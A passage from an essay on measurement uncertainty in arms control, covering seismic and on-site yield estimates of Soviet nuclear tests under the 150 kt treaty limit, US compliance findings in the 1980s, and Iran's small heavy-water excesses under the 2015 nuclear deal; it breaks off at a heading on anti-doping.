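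Evernden and Marsh also compared the bias with what was known about Soviet warheads. US intelligence had used non-seismic evidence to estimate that the warheads on several new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kt. Five large tests on Novaya Zemlya before 1976 had magnitudes of 6.4 to 6.5. A correction of 0.2 gives yields of 600 to 800 kt, a range in which the Soviet Union had no known warheads, while a correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kt. The warhead estimates are a useful check because their errors have nothing to do with rock, but the comparison assumes that the Soviets tested these warheads at full yield.

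Another of their comparisons is less convincing. Without a correction, the first three years of Soviet underground testing show a peak at 80 to 112 kt and no tests between 10 and 14 kt, whereas American tests in the corresponding years were mostly smaller. A correction above 0.35 makes the two programmes look alike. Evernden and Marsh argue that they should, because physics and military needs constrain both sides in the same way. That may be so, but the yield estimates were partly supposed to establish whether the Soviet programme resembled the American one.

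The Office of Technology Assessment printed calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kt, averaging 153 kt. Adding surface waves where they were available lowered the average to 150 kt. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation used 0.35 to make the P waves consistent with the surface waves.

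The same report has a better control, which is a comparison with American tests. When analysts used a somewhat lower correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kt. About as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts applied the same method to them. A few high estimates are therefore not evidence against one country in particular.

### An educated guess?

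Any bias correction was to some extent an educated guess. The official one averaged several researchers' estimates, not all of which were independent, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that most of the evidence was indirect. The government had also raised its correction several times in a decade, and its formulas were secret, so outsiders could not check them. Evernden and Marsh maintain that officials chose a correction of 0.2 in 1977 without giving a reason, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. They say this choice became the basis for later charges of Soviet cheating.

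The objection matters more for the size of the correction than for whether one was needed. The published methods gave values between about 0.3 and 0.45, so a correction of zero was never reasonable, and by the 1980s neither was 0.2. Choosing a value within that range was hard. An explosion estimated at 150 kt with a correction of 0.35 comes out at 110 kt with 0.45 and 175 kt with 0.30. Arguments about mantle temperatures could not show whether a test had exceeded the limit by 10%, so seismologists needed at least one Soviet explosion of known yield.

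Until the late 1980s, seismologists had an approximate yield for only one test at the relevant part of the site, an explosion of January 1965 for which the Soviet Union had released the figure. This test was poorly suited to calibration because it was shallow and blew out a large crater, so its magnitude was probably lower than that of a contained test of the same size. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) combined three seismic measures to compare the sizes of Soviet tests. Sykes reports that they used the 1965 explosion to convert their results into kilotons. They had to correct for its shallow depth, and any error in that correction affected all their yield estimates.

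Hansen and Ringdal (1989) found that a single good station could measure the Lg magnitude of a Soviet test to within 0.03 to 0.04 units (one standard deviation). This precision made it easy to tell which of two tests was larger, and by how much. But they cautioned that they needed more data before they could say how accurate the resulting yields were.

### A Soviet test of known yield

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one nuclear test at its site. The Soviet test took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used body and surface waves to estimate its yield at 113 kt, with an uncertainty factor of 1.62 at 95% confidence. Their formulas predated the test, so they could not have adjusted them to fit its results.

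The American team's on-site measurement gave 115 kt, and the Soviet team's gave 122 kt. The *New York Times* reported these figures, and both governments were still keeping the official results secret when Sykes wrote in 1991. The agreement was closer than one would expect, since an estimate with an uncertainty factor of 1.62 comes within 8% of the true yield only about a quarter of the time.

The luck does not matter much for the main question. Without a correction, the Nevada formula would have put the same explosion at well over 300 kt, and no plausible error in the on-site measurement could explain a gap that large. The case against a correction of 0.2 is weaker. That correction would have given a P-wave estimate of roughly 180 kt, and random error in a single test could explain a good part of the difference.

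In 1989 the Soviet scientists Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov published more yields in an article on the characteristics of 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk (listed in Ringdal 1989). The yields came from tests between 1961 and 1972, before the treaty. Seismologists wanted to use the data for calibration but first needed to know whether they could trust it.

Sykes checked the newly published Soviet yields by first fitting a line without them. He took explosions of announced yield in other parts of the world, adjusted their magnitudes for the rock at each site, and fitted a line relating magnitude to yield. For the difference between Nevada and the south-western part of the Soviet site, he used 0.351 magnitude units, which other researchers had derived from the weakening of P waves. When he added the Soviet yields and fitted the line again, it hardly changed. The table compares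 his calculated yields with the published ones and includes the 1988 test.

| Soviet test | Published or on-site yield | Seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1972 | 16 kt | 18 kt |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 kt | 154 kt |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 kt | 138 kt |
| 14 September 1988 | 115 and 122 kt | 113 kt |

The three tests of 1972 would not have convinced a determined sceptic on their own. If the true bias were only 0.2 and the Soviet Union had published yields about a third too low, Sykes would have found the same agreement. The 1988 test makes this unlikely, because an American team itself measured the yield. Together, the earlier results and the 1988 test are a good answer to the charge of guesswork.

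The same study showed that a single correction for the whole site was too simple. P-wave magnitudes varied systematically across the Shagan River area, where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. Relative to Lg magnitudes, they were about 0.145 units lower in the north-east than in the south-west, enough to change a yield estimate by a factor of 1.5. Sykes divided the area into three zones and corrected each separately. He concluded that without such a division, P-wave estimates could not be accurate to better than a factor of about 1.4.

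Formulas from different studies are not interchangeable. Sykes's formula for the south-western zone, mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log *Y*, converts a magnitude of 6.1 to 113 kt instead of 158 kt. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study computed its magnitudes, since the yields Sykes calculated were within about 15% of Ringdal and Marshall's. An analyst who combines one study's magnitude with another's formula may introduce a new bias without noticing.

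For tests after the treaty took effect, Sykes averaged yield estimates from P and Lg waves, or used P waves alone where he had no Lg data. Five of the resulting yields were above the 150 kt limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt, but all were within about 13% of it. Random error averaged about 14% at 95% confidence, and the calibration could also be off by as much as a factor of 1.2. Sykes concluded that the tests were consistent with Soviet compliance, and that seismology could not reliably detect an excess of 10% or less. Foreign seismologists could identify a test of more than about 190 kt as a clear breach, but they still could not establish the slight breaches that the two governments had agreed to excuse.

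### Measuring at the test site

The on-site measurements of 1988 were hydrodynamic, which means they estimated yield from the speed of the shock wave in the surrounding rock. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, and the rock flows like a liquid under the pressure. The American technique, CORRTEX, dates from the mid-1970s. For a yield near 150 kt, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface send pulses down the cable and time their return. The return time gives the length of cable still intact, and therefore the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

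Analysts fit a simple formula to these measurements. If *R* is the radius in metres, *t* the time in milliseconds and *W* the yield in kilotons, then

*R* = 6.29 × *W*^(1/3) × (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475.

For a 150 kt explosion, the useful measurements come between about 0.5 and 2.6 milliseconds, while the shock wave grows from 11 to 24 metres. During this interval its speed depends relatively little on the type of rock, at least in the kinds of rock where the United States had tested. The reason was not well understood, and the formula is only a fit to past explosions.

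Technicians survey the hole with laser or gyroscopic instruments because a small error in the radius causes a large error in the yield. In the formula, the radius at a fixed time is proportional to the yield to the power 0.175, so the yield is proportional to the radius to the power 5.7. An error of 1% in the radius therefore causes an error of nearly 6% in the yield. If the hole drifts so that the cable is one metre from where the analysts think it is, their estimate of a yield near 150 kt will be wrong by about 50 kt.

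US officials claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX at the Soviet sites, for yields above 50 kt. Some scientists thought the true figure was somewhat larger. The claim was partly an extrapolation from Nevada, where the precision was about 1.2, and it applied only to kinds of rock familiar from American experience. At the time, the United States had about 100 CORRTEX measurements with the cable in the same hole as the device, but only a few with the cable in a separate hole.

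| Method | Factor of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|
| P waves alone, Nevada | 1.45 |
| Three types of wave combined, Nevada | 1.33 |
| Combined waves, Soviet site without calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Combined waves, Soviet site with calibration | 1.3 (expected) |
| CORRTEX, Soviet site, above 50 kt | 1.3 (claimed) |
| Radiochemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 |

Radiochemical analysis was the most accurate method, but it needs access to the site and may require information about the weapon's design, which no government would willingly give a rival.

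CORRTEX can also be biased, as Lamb argued every method can be. For a small explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, the formula gave on average about 60% of the true yield. A large canister around the device, or a tunnel beside it, can distort the shock wave or crush the cable early. The visiting side therefore has to examine the rock, watch the hole being filled and limit the size of the canister. A team might spend ten weeks at the other country's test site, and its equipment could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the weapon.

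According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismologists could calibrate the site using a few explosions measured with CORRTEX, then monitor later tests from a distance with an uncertainty factor of about 1.3. Soviet seismologists reported that they already achieved a factor of 1.2 at their own site. Calibration also improves the yield estimates of every earlier test that was recorded. However, because Shagan River differs from zone to zone, a calibration explosion in one zone does not give the right correction for another.

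Averaging a CORRTEX measurement with a seismic estimate improves precision if their errors are independent. If each has an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the average has a factor of about 1.2, and the decision limit for a 5% rate of false accusation falls to about 175 kt, compared with 268 kt for a factor of two. But if CORRTEX supplied the calibration for the seismic formula, an error in the CORRTEX measurements carries over into the seismic estimates, so the two methods will agree even when both are wrong.

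### What the 1990 protocol allowed

The June 1990 protocol established a right to on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kt. The United States had proposed the same threshold in the 1980s, and officials claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX above that yield. Smaller explosions are harder to measure this way. At 1 kt, the useful part of the shock wave lies at radii of only 2 to 4.5 metres, so a cable hole hundreds of metres long would have to pass within about three metres of the device.

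Because the threshold depends on the planned yield, a government could in principle avoid measurement by announcing a smaller test than it intended to fire. But if it announced 45 kt and fired 160 kt, the magnitude would be about 0.4 units higher than expected. Even with a factor of uncertainty of two, a 160 kt explosion would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing an estimate as low as 45 kt. Distant seismic stations could therefore expose a false announcement of that size, and the closer measurements were needed mainly for tests near 150 kt.

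## How the United States reached a finding of "likely violation"

In January 1984, after years of American protests about individual tests, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150 kt limit. The administration relied mainly on seismic estimates, with a bias correction that scientists disputed, and it called its evidence ambiguous. An American team did not measure a Soviet test on site until four and a half years later.

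### Three large tests in the summer of 1979

The Soviet Union conducted large nuclear tests on 23 June 1979, in early August and a little later that month. On 22 August the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, alerted President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to the third test. Schlesinger thought there was a high probability that it had exceeded the 150 kt limit, and wanted an explanation from Moscow. As defense secretary in 1974, he had insisted that the limit be no lower than 150 kt, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

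Two members of Brzezinski's staff, Marcum and Brement (1979), were less certain. In *Soviet Nuclear Test*, they called the warning "technically correct" but told Brzezinski that other seismic data, which they did not fully understand, pointed to a considerably smaller yield. They still thought Schlesinger's concerns were well founded. The State Department delivered a formal protest the same afternoon.

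The estimates are still secret, but invented numbers show how both views could be reasonable. Suppose one seismic method gives 250 kt, with a factor of uncertainty of two and no bias. If the analyst knows nothing else about the test, the probability that it exceeded 150 kt is about 93%. If a second method, independent and equally precise, gives 130 kt, the combined estimate is 180 kt and the probability falls to about 77%. Neither result would justify an accusation under a rule that allows false accusations in only 5% of tests at the limit.

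Marcum and Brement also called in a Soviet diplomat, Bessmertnykh, and asked whether his government still meant to observe the limit after three such large explosions. He strongly reaffirmed that it considered itself bound. When he tried to find out whether the Americans were more worried about the reaction at home than about the yield, they told him that their concern was the size of the explosions. Brzezinski informed Schlesinger that the United States had asked for technical data on all three tests. The 1976 understanding excused no more than two breaches a year, so it would not have covered all three tests if each had exceeded 150 kt.

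The two governments had much the same exchange in 1976. In *Recent Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Scowcroft told President Ford that two explosions that July might have exceeded 150 kt. The estimated yield of the first depended on its exact location. If analysts had misplaced it by a kilometre or two, the device had exploded in looser rock, which passes on less of the energy, and its yield was higher than they thought. *Soviet Nuclear Explosions*, from the U.S. Embassy in the Soviet Union, reports that a Soviet foreign ministry official, Roland Timerbayev, told an American diplomat in August that a press statement would flatly deny any breach.

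### The test of 14 September 1980

The Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior officials that met at the White House, discussed another large Soviet test ten days after it took place. Because the members were unsure of the yield, they wanted more technical talks with the British and a new review by an outside panel of scientists. The Soviet Union had already rejected American requests for consultations, so the committee agreed that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie should press the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to accept them. Muskie would also warn him that the dispute could badly damage the chances of ratifying SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Muskie and Gromyko met for three hours the next day, but neither raised the subject.

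The committee also considered whether the United States should prepare to test above 150 kt itself. The Energy Department wanted to start drilling a deep hole, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the idea. The State Department, the Defense Department and ACDA opposed it, partly because they were unsure of the Soviet yield. Carter wrote in the margin that nothing should happen unless he was convinced that the United States really needed such a test and was ready to abandon the test-ban agreement.

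Public claims about the same explosion differed by a factor of more than four. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980) reported that Representative Robin Beard, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, put the yield at 320 to 640 kt, and that other congressional sources suggested about 700 kt. In a parliamentary answer published in Hansard (1981), the British government judged that the yield was "probably about 150 kilotons" and that the data did not allow a precise conclusion. The middle of Beard's range is about 450 kt, which is close to the yield that a Nevada formula with no bias correction would give for a 150 kt test in Kazakhstan. Beard did not explain how he arrived at his range, so this may be a coincidence.

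The magazine also cited satellite photographs, which showed that Soviet measurement vans had stood about twice as far from the explosion as usual and that the ground had cracked and sunk more than after smaller tests. Such evidence is useful because mantle temperature does not affect it. But the position of the vans shows at most what yield the Soviets expected or feared, and the damage to the ground depends on the depth of the device and the local rock as well as on the yield. According to the State Department, the United States repeatedly accused Moscow that autumn of breaking the limit.

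### The reports to Congress

Under Reagan, the protests became formal findings. Congress had required a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements, and the White House (1984) sent the first on 23 January 1984. It covered seven issues, the last of which was the yield of nuclear tests. Later reports and directives addressed the subject again almost every year.

| Date | Finding on the 150 kt limit |
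|---|---|
| January 1984 | Evidence ambiguous, no definitive conclusion, but "a number of tests" a likely violation |
| February 1985 | Soviet Union "likely to have violated" the limit |
| December 1985 | Ambiguities and verification uncertainties continue; likely violation reaffirmed |
| February 1987 | Finding stands for the present, while the government reviews its methods |
| December 1987 | No new finding; update to follow no earlier than spring |

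The 1984 public report did not give yields, the number of suspect tests, or a confidence level. It mentioned the agreement to excuse one or two slight breaches a year but did not explain why the suspect tests fell outside it.

The report also had a legal gap. Neither country had ratified the treaty, so the administration based the Soviet obligation on a rule of international law that forbids signatories from defeating a treaty's "object and purpose" before ratification. A 400 kt test would plainly defeat the purpose of a 150 kt limit, but it is much harder to say this of a 165 kt test. To find a violation of the legal obligation, the administration needed to show that the excess was large, and its public report did not address the size of the excess.

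Reagan approved more detailed findings on 20 December 1985 in a then-secret directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985). He conceded that ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet tests and uncertainties in verification had continued through the year, but reaffirmed the finding of likely violation. He discussed the military benefit to Moscow only conditionally, in case yields had been "substantially above 150 kilotons". He also complained that the tests had continued despite American requests for corrective measures. If the Soviet Union was keeping to 150 kt, it could satisfy such a request only by testing at lower yields than the treaty required or by providing data.

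By February 1987 the administration was less sure. In a directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1987), Reagan wrote that the finding stood "with our existing knowledge of this complex topic". He ordered new studies of seismic and non-seismic methods of estimating yield, with a preliminary report due by 17 April. When Carlucci sent Reagan the directive, he apologized in *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* for its lateness, which he blamed partly on how contentious most of the compliance issues were. The public version, which the White House (1987) issued in March, repeated the December 1985 statement that the Soviet Union "has likely violated" the treaty.

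Nine months later, the studies were still unfinished. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that he would report on the treaty later and did not expect to update the finding before the spring. He added that the United States had been concerned enough about one Soviet test that year to raise it with Moscow. In a statement the same day, the White House (1987) listed the treaties the Soviet Union had violated and did not include the TTBT.

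### What "likely" meant

The December 1985 directive covered many treaties, so readers can compare its wording on nuclear tests with its wording on other charges. Several of the other charges concern the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against ballistic missiles.

| Grade | Example | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | A large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia | Its location, orientation and capability |
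| Violation | The SS-25, a second new long-range missile | "Convincing evidence" from nearly three years of flight tests |
| Probable violation | Testing air-defence and missile-defence equipment together | Too little to assess compliance fully, but many incidents over a long period |
| Likely violation | Nuclear tests above 150 kt | Ambiguous test pattern, uncertain verification |
| Potential violation | Movable missile-defence components | Ambiguous |
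| Ambiguous situation | Fast reloading of missile-defence launchers | No finding either way |

The administration did not define these grades. In one passage of the directive, Reagan summed up the findings as violations, probable violations and ambiguous situations, which suggests that "likely" and "probable" meant the same thing. A "violation" seems to have required something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Probable" and "likely" are closer to the civil standard of "more likely true than not". An "ambiguous situation" met neither standard.

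The civil standard of proof is weak when applied to a measured limit. An accuser who has no other information and considers each test separately would in effect be using simple acceptance, and would make a false accusation in half of all tests at the limit. A statement about "a number of tests" could be much stronger, but not if all the estimates share a mistaken bias correction.

The history of the other charges supports this reading. In January 1984 the administration called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation and the SS-25 a "probable" one. By its next report, in February 1985, it called both violations without qualification, because further observation had removed the doubt (White House 1985). The charge about nuclear tests never rose above "likely". According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union set off 61 more underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, but applying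 the same formula to more recordings could not show whether the formula was right.

The administration chose to be stricter about evidence of chemical attacks. In the same directive, Reagan reported no confirmed chemical attacks in Laos, Kampuchea or Afghanistan in 1985 "according to our strict standards of evidence", but he mentioned no such standard for nuclear yields.

*Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a report by scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, provides methods for combining the error in yield estimates with other factors, such as the prior probability of a violation, its military significance, the consequences of responding wrongly, and the effect of a response on later Soviet behaviour. Officials could have used such a framework to say how much of the finding came from seismology and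 how much from their general view of Soviet conduct. The public reports do not separate the two.

### The case for the charge

Reagan told Congress that strict compliance with all provisions was fundamental and that his administration would accept nothing less. In the December 1985 directive, he argued that even violations of little military importance could become precedents for more threatening ones. This is a sensible policy towards proven breaches, but it does not address how strong the proof should be. It is also somewhat at odds with the 1976 understanding, in which the United States had agreed to overlook small accidental breaches.

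Supporters of the charge also had technical arguments. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (Heritage Foundation, 1984) sets them out, and the best one avoids the bias problem by comparing Soviet tests only with each other. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same mantle, so the bias, whatever its size, cancels out of the ratio of their yields. The Heritage Foundation reported that the large tests at Shagan River after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were at the 150 kt limit, the later ones were at about 300 kt. For the later tests to be at the limit, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at half the permitted yield, which the Heritage Foundation found incredible.

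The comparison is sound, apart from the differences Sykes later found between zones of the Shagan River area. The weak step is the claim that nobody would test at half the limit. Both countries had fired many large tests before the limit took effect in March 1976. The director of Livermore testified in 1987 that the United States had gained enough data from these tests to certify the warheads of its new MX and Trident II missiles, and that American planners normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. If so, Soviet designers had less need for large tests in the first years of the treaty. They may also have kept a wide margin below the limit at first.

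The Heritage Foundation also argued from the number of high estimates, counting 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared substantially above 150 kt. Suppose this means estimates above 268 kt, the decision limit for a factor-of-two uncertainty. With no bias, only 5% of tests at 150 kt would produce such an estimate, so it would take about 300 of them to produce 15. The Soviet Union conducted only about 278 tests of all sizes between 1976 and 1990, so random error is not a plausible explanation, but bias is. If officials corrected by 0.2 magnitude units when the true figure was 0.35, about 40 tests at 150 kt would be enough to produce 15 high estimates, or about 20 if the true figure was 0.45.

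The Heritage Foundation also regarded the bias correction as political. Until 1977 the government had assumed no bias. The Carter White House then ordered a new method that roughly halved the estimates, and tests that had seemed to be near 300 kt became compliant. When later tests again appeared to be twice the limit, the Heritage Foundation argued that the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly four for the Soviet Union to have complied. It offered this as a sign of how far officials would have to stretch the science. But a correction of 0.45, the value that Evernden and Marsh later derived for Semipalatinsk, does lower the estimates by a factor of nearly four.

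The timing of the 1977 decision may well have been political, but the need for a correction predated the Carter administration. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the mantle is cool. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt for it. So twelve years before the correction, the government had a test of known yield that its formula overestimated almost fourfold. Evernden and Marsh also objected to the 1977 figure, but they argued that it was too small.

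Soviet secrecy also raised suspicion. Moscow had refused consultations and, according to the Heritage Foundation, rejected further talks on verification, including a proposal to measure yields with a cable near the explosion. A government with nothing to hide could have ended the dispute by allowing such a measurement, so the rejection counts against the Soviet Union. Its refusal to hand over yield data is weaker evidence, because the treaty provided for a data exchange on ratification and the United States did not ratify. The Heritage Foundation also argued that Soviet yield data would change nothing because Moscow could falsify them. If so, withholding the data is not much evidence of a violation.

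Finally, the Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet record on other treaties became more relevant when the technical evidence was inconclusive. It is legitimate to use prior knowledge this way, but that knowledge can affect the conclusion more than the measurement does. Suppose a test was either 150 or 300 kt, and the estimate is 250 kt with a factor of uncertainty of two. That estimate is about 2.5 times as likely if the yield was 300 kt as if it was 150 kt. An analyst who initially thought cheating was 10% likely should now put the probability at about 22%, and one who started at 80% should put it at about 91%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same measurement. When an official says on this basis that a violation is "likely", that judgment depends as much on the official's view of the Soviet Union as on the seismic result.

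### Dissent inside and outside the government

The Central Intelligence Agency changed its method a month after Reagan signed the December 1985 directive. Outside expert panels commissioned by the Air Force and a Pentagon research agency had recommended a change. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* that the new procedures lowered government estimates of Soviet yields by about 20%. With the slope of 0.75 used earlier, that reduction corresponds to raising the bias correction by only about 0.07 magnitude units. Some Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the range of error.

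Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, had opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. But if the readings could not support a lower estimate, they could not support a finding of "likely violation" either. The administration would have needed sufficient evidence from other sources, and the public reports did not present any.

The dissenters were not united in wanting easier terms for Moscow. *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* (Gordon, 1986) reports that in December 1986 the CIA called the administration's plan for measuring Soviet tests with CORRTEX, the cable method, "deficient". Under this plan each side would announce its tests of 75 kt or more, and the other could measure them directly. If a country fired none that large for six months, the other could measure its largest test in a specified area. Energy Department officials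 feared that Soviet visitors would learn too much about American weapons. Other officials replied that the CIA wanted more information than it needed, because a few direct measurements would calibrate the seismic estimates of all the other tests.

Outside the government, several seismologists rejected the finding. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) concluded from recalculated yields that the Soviet Union had complied and that the treaty had held back Soviet development of new warheads. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few tests still appear to exceed 150 kt with the best estimate of the bias, but all lie within the 90% confidence range expected for yields at or below the limit.

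Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in order to keep testing. They say the Reagan administration did not want additional limits, and that a dispute over the existing treaty postponed any discussion of them. In their view, verification was never the main obstacle. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, so both had their own views on the subject. Their claim about motives is harder to prove than their claim about yields, but it helps explain why officials who thought the evidence ambiguous were content to repeat the finding for three years without settling the question.

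The critics were right about the yields. The later calibration data rule out regular tests of 300 kt. They are consistent with a few slight breaches, but the administration had not accused the Soviet Union of those.

### The charge when the Senate voted

The Senate consented to ratification of the TTBT and its companion treaty on 25 September 1990, with no votes against. Senate leaders had agreed beforehand that nobody would offer amendments. By then the two governments had negotiated the new verification protocols. In June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, they had also exchanged the yield data that the treaty called for.

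It is unclear whether the United States ever formally withdrew the finding. The Soviet government denied every accusation, but the Senate did not have to settle the dispute before voting on the treaty. Senators who believed that the Soviet Union had cheated could vote for it because the new protocols would detect any further violations, and those who did not believe the charge had no reason to oppose it.

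### The 2026 allegation against China

In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide monitoring network, replied that it had recorded two events that were too small for it to assess their cause.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States and China have signed but not ratified, sets a zero-yield standard: it bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Disputes under the 150 kt limit were about the size of Soviet tests that both sides agreed had taken place, whereas the question in the Chinese case is whether a nuclear explosion took place at all. A factor of uncertainty does not help to answer it, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The relevant threshold is the smallest event that the monitoring network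 can both detect and identify as an explosion. Below that level, seismic data can neither prove nor disprove the charge, so the accuser needs other evidence.

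## Small overshoots in three other regimes: heavy water, anti-doping and car emissions

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for nuclear tests but never on how to treat the error in measuring them. Regimes with much better instruments still have to decide how to treat a small excess, and they have made different choices. When Iran held slightly too much heavy water in 2016, diplomats got rid of the excess without ruling on whether it was a violation. Anti-doping authorities publish a decision limit above the legal threshold. The European Union multiplied its limit on nitrogen oxides from cars by a factor, and three cities sued over the change.

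### Iran's heavy water

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. It allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are good at making plutonium. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), therefore covered Iran's stock of heavy water.

Paragraph 14 of EEAS's *Annex I*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the nuclear provisions, reads more like a forecast than a cap. Iran's heavy water needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until the rebuilt research reactor at Arak starts up, and 90 tonnes afterwards. Iran has to make anything beyond its needs available for export. The same annex is stricter about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, allowing Iran to operate "no more than" 5,060 at its Natanz plant.

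The Joint Commission (2016), the body in which the parties oversaw the deal, gave a firmer reading. On 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect, it approved a plan under which Iran would first send abroad any heavy water above 130 tonnes. It described this as a common understanding of what the parties had promised. But the decision covered only the days before the deal began, and did not say what should happen if the stock grew again.

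Iran's stock of heavy water grew again within a month. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report of 26 February, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), inspectors sealed 20 tonnes for export on 13 and 14 February, found a total stock of 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, and confirmed that the 20 tonnes had left on 24 February. The IAEA wrote that the stock "had reached" 130.9 tonnes and was now below 130. It did not write that Iran had exceeded a limit, although it used "exceeded" in the same report for enriched uranium, writing that Iran's stock "has not exceeded 300 kg".

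A US official said that Iran had briefly exceeded its limit by less than a ton and had made no effort to hide anything, according to Rudaw, an Iraqi Kurdish news outlet. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, thought this too lenient. Its *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) pointed to a footnote in which the IAEA promised to verify the shipped quantity later. The complaint has some force, since the IAEA did not do so until 21 April, but inspectors had already verified and sealed the 20 tonnes before shipment.

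The autumn episode was smaller but harder to excuse. According to the IAEA's November report, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the stock reached 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concerns with the head of Iran's atomic energy organization on 2 November. On 8 November the stock was 130.1 tonnes, and on 9 November Iran announced a plan to export 5 tonnes.

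Iran then added another 6 tonnes to the shipment. The IAEA reported in December that the 11 tonnes left on 19 November and that inspectors verified the quantity at its destination on 6 December. Iran had removed about a hundred times the excess. Its production plant had a nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year, and at that rate it could run for roughly eight months before the stock reached the limit again.

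Nobody seems to have disputed the measurements, though measurement error could have mattered in November. The IAEA reported the stock to the nearest tenth of a tonne, without an uncertainty. The February excess was 0.7% of the limit, which is large for a liquid that inspectors can measure in storage. The November excess was less than 0.1%. An inspector could be 95% sure that a reading of 130.1 tonnes meant a stock above 130 only if the standard uncertainty were under about 0.06 tonnes, or 0.05% of the total.

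The dispute was over whether 130 tonnes was a strict limit. Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, reported the November figure for Reuters and called 130 tonnes a "soft limit". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* treats it as a cap and the excess as a violation. The institute saw no justification for the excess, because Iran had kept producing heavy water for two weeks after reaching 130.0 tonnes and could have poured the surplus into a river.

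The opposition outlet NCRI Iran News (2017) quoted Iran's position that the deal did not require it to ship out heavy water before it had found a buyer. On this view, Iran could keep any amount at home as long as it was offering the excess for sale. The United States replied that the excess "cannot remain in Iran".

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* later added 11 tonnes held abroad to the 124.2 tonnes in Iran, for a total of 135.2 tonnes, again over the limit. Counting the heavy water held abroad is hard to reconcile with the Joint Commission's decision, under which the surplus was expected to wait outside Iran for a buyer.

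Iran's argument fits the text of paragraph 14 fairly well, but the Joint Commission had already read the paragraph as a ceiling on how much heavy water Iran could keep in the country. Iran twice acted in line with that reading by shipping out the excess. In practice, 130 tonnes was a firm limit with an unwritten tolerance for small, brief excesses. Amano (2016) told the board in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* that the stock had exceeded 130 tonnes for the second time. He added that such situations "should be avoided in future" to maintain international confidence, according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016).

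That was a warning, not a finding of violation. The Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify and report, and the deal had a separate procedure for disputes between the parties. None of them appears to have used it over heavy water that year. This treatment of a small overshoot resembles the 1976 understanding on slight breaches of the nuclear test limit, except that the JCPOA had no written allowance for them.

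A later excess shows how much the circumstances mattered. In November 2019, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to abandon its commitments, Iran told the agency that it had passed 130 tonnes, and the IAEA (2019) measured 131.5. The excess was only 0.6 tonnes larger than in February 2016, but by then Iran was exceeding the limits as a matter of policy.

### The decision limit in anti-doping

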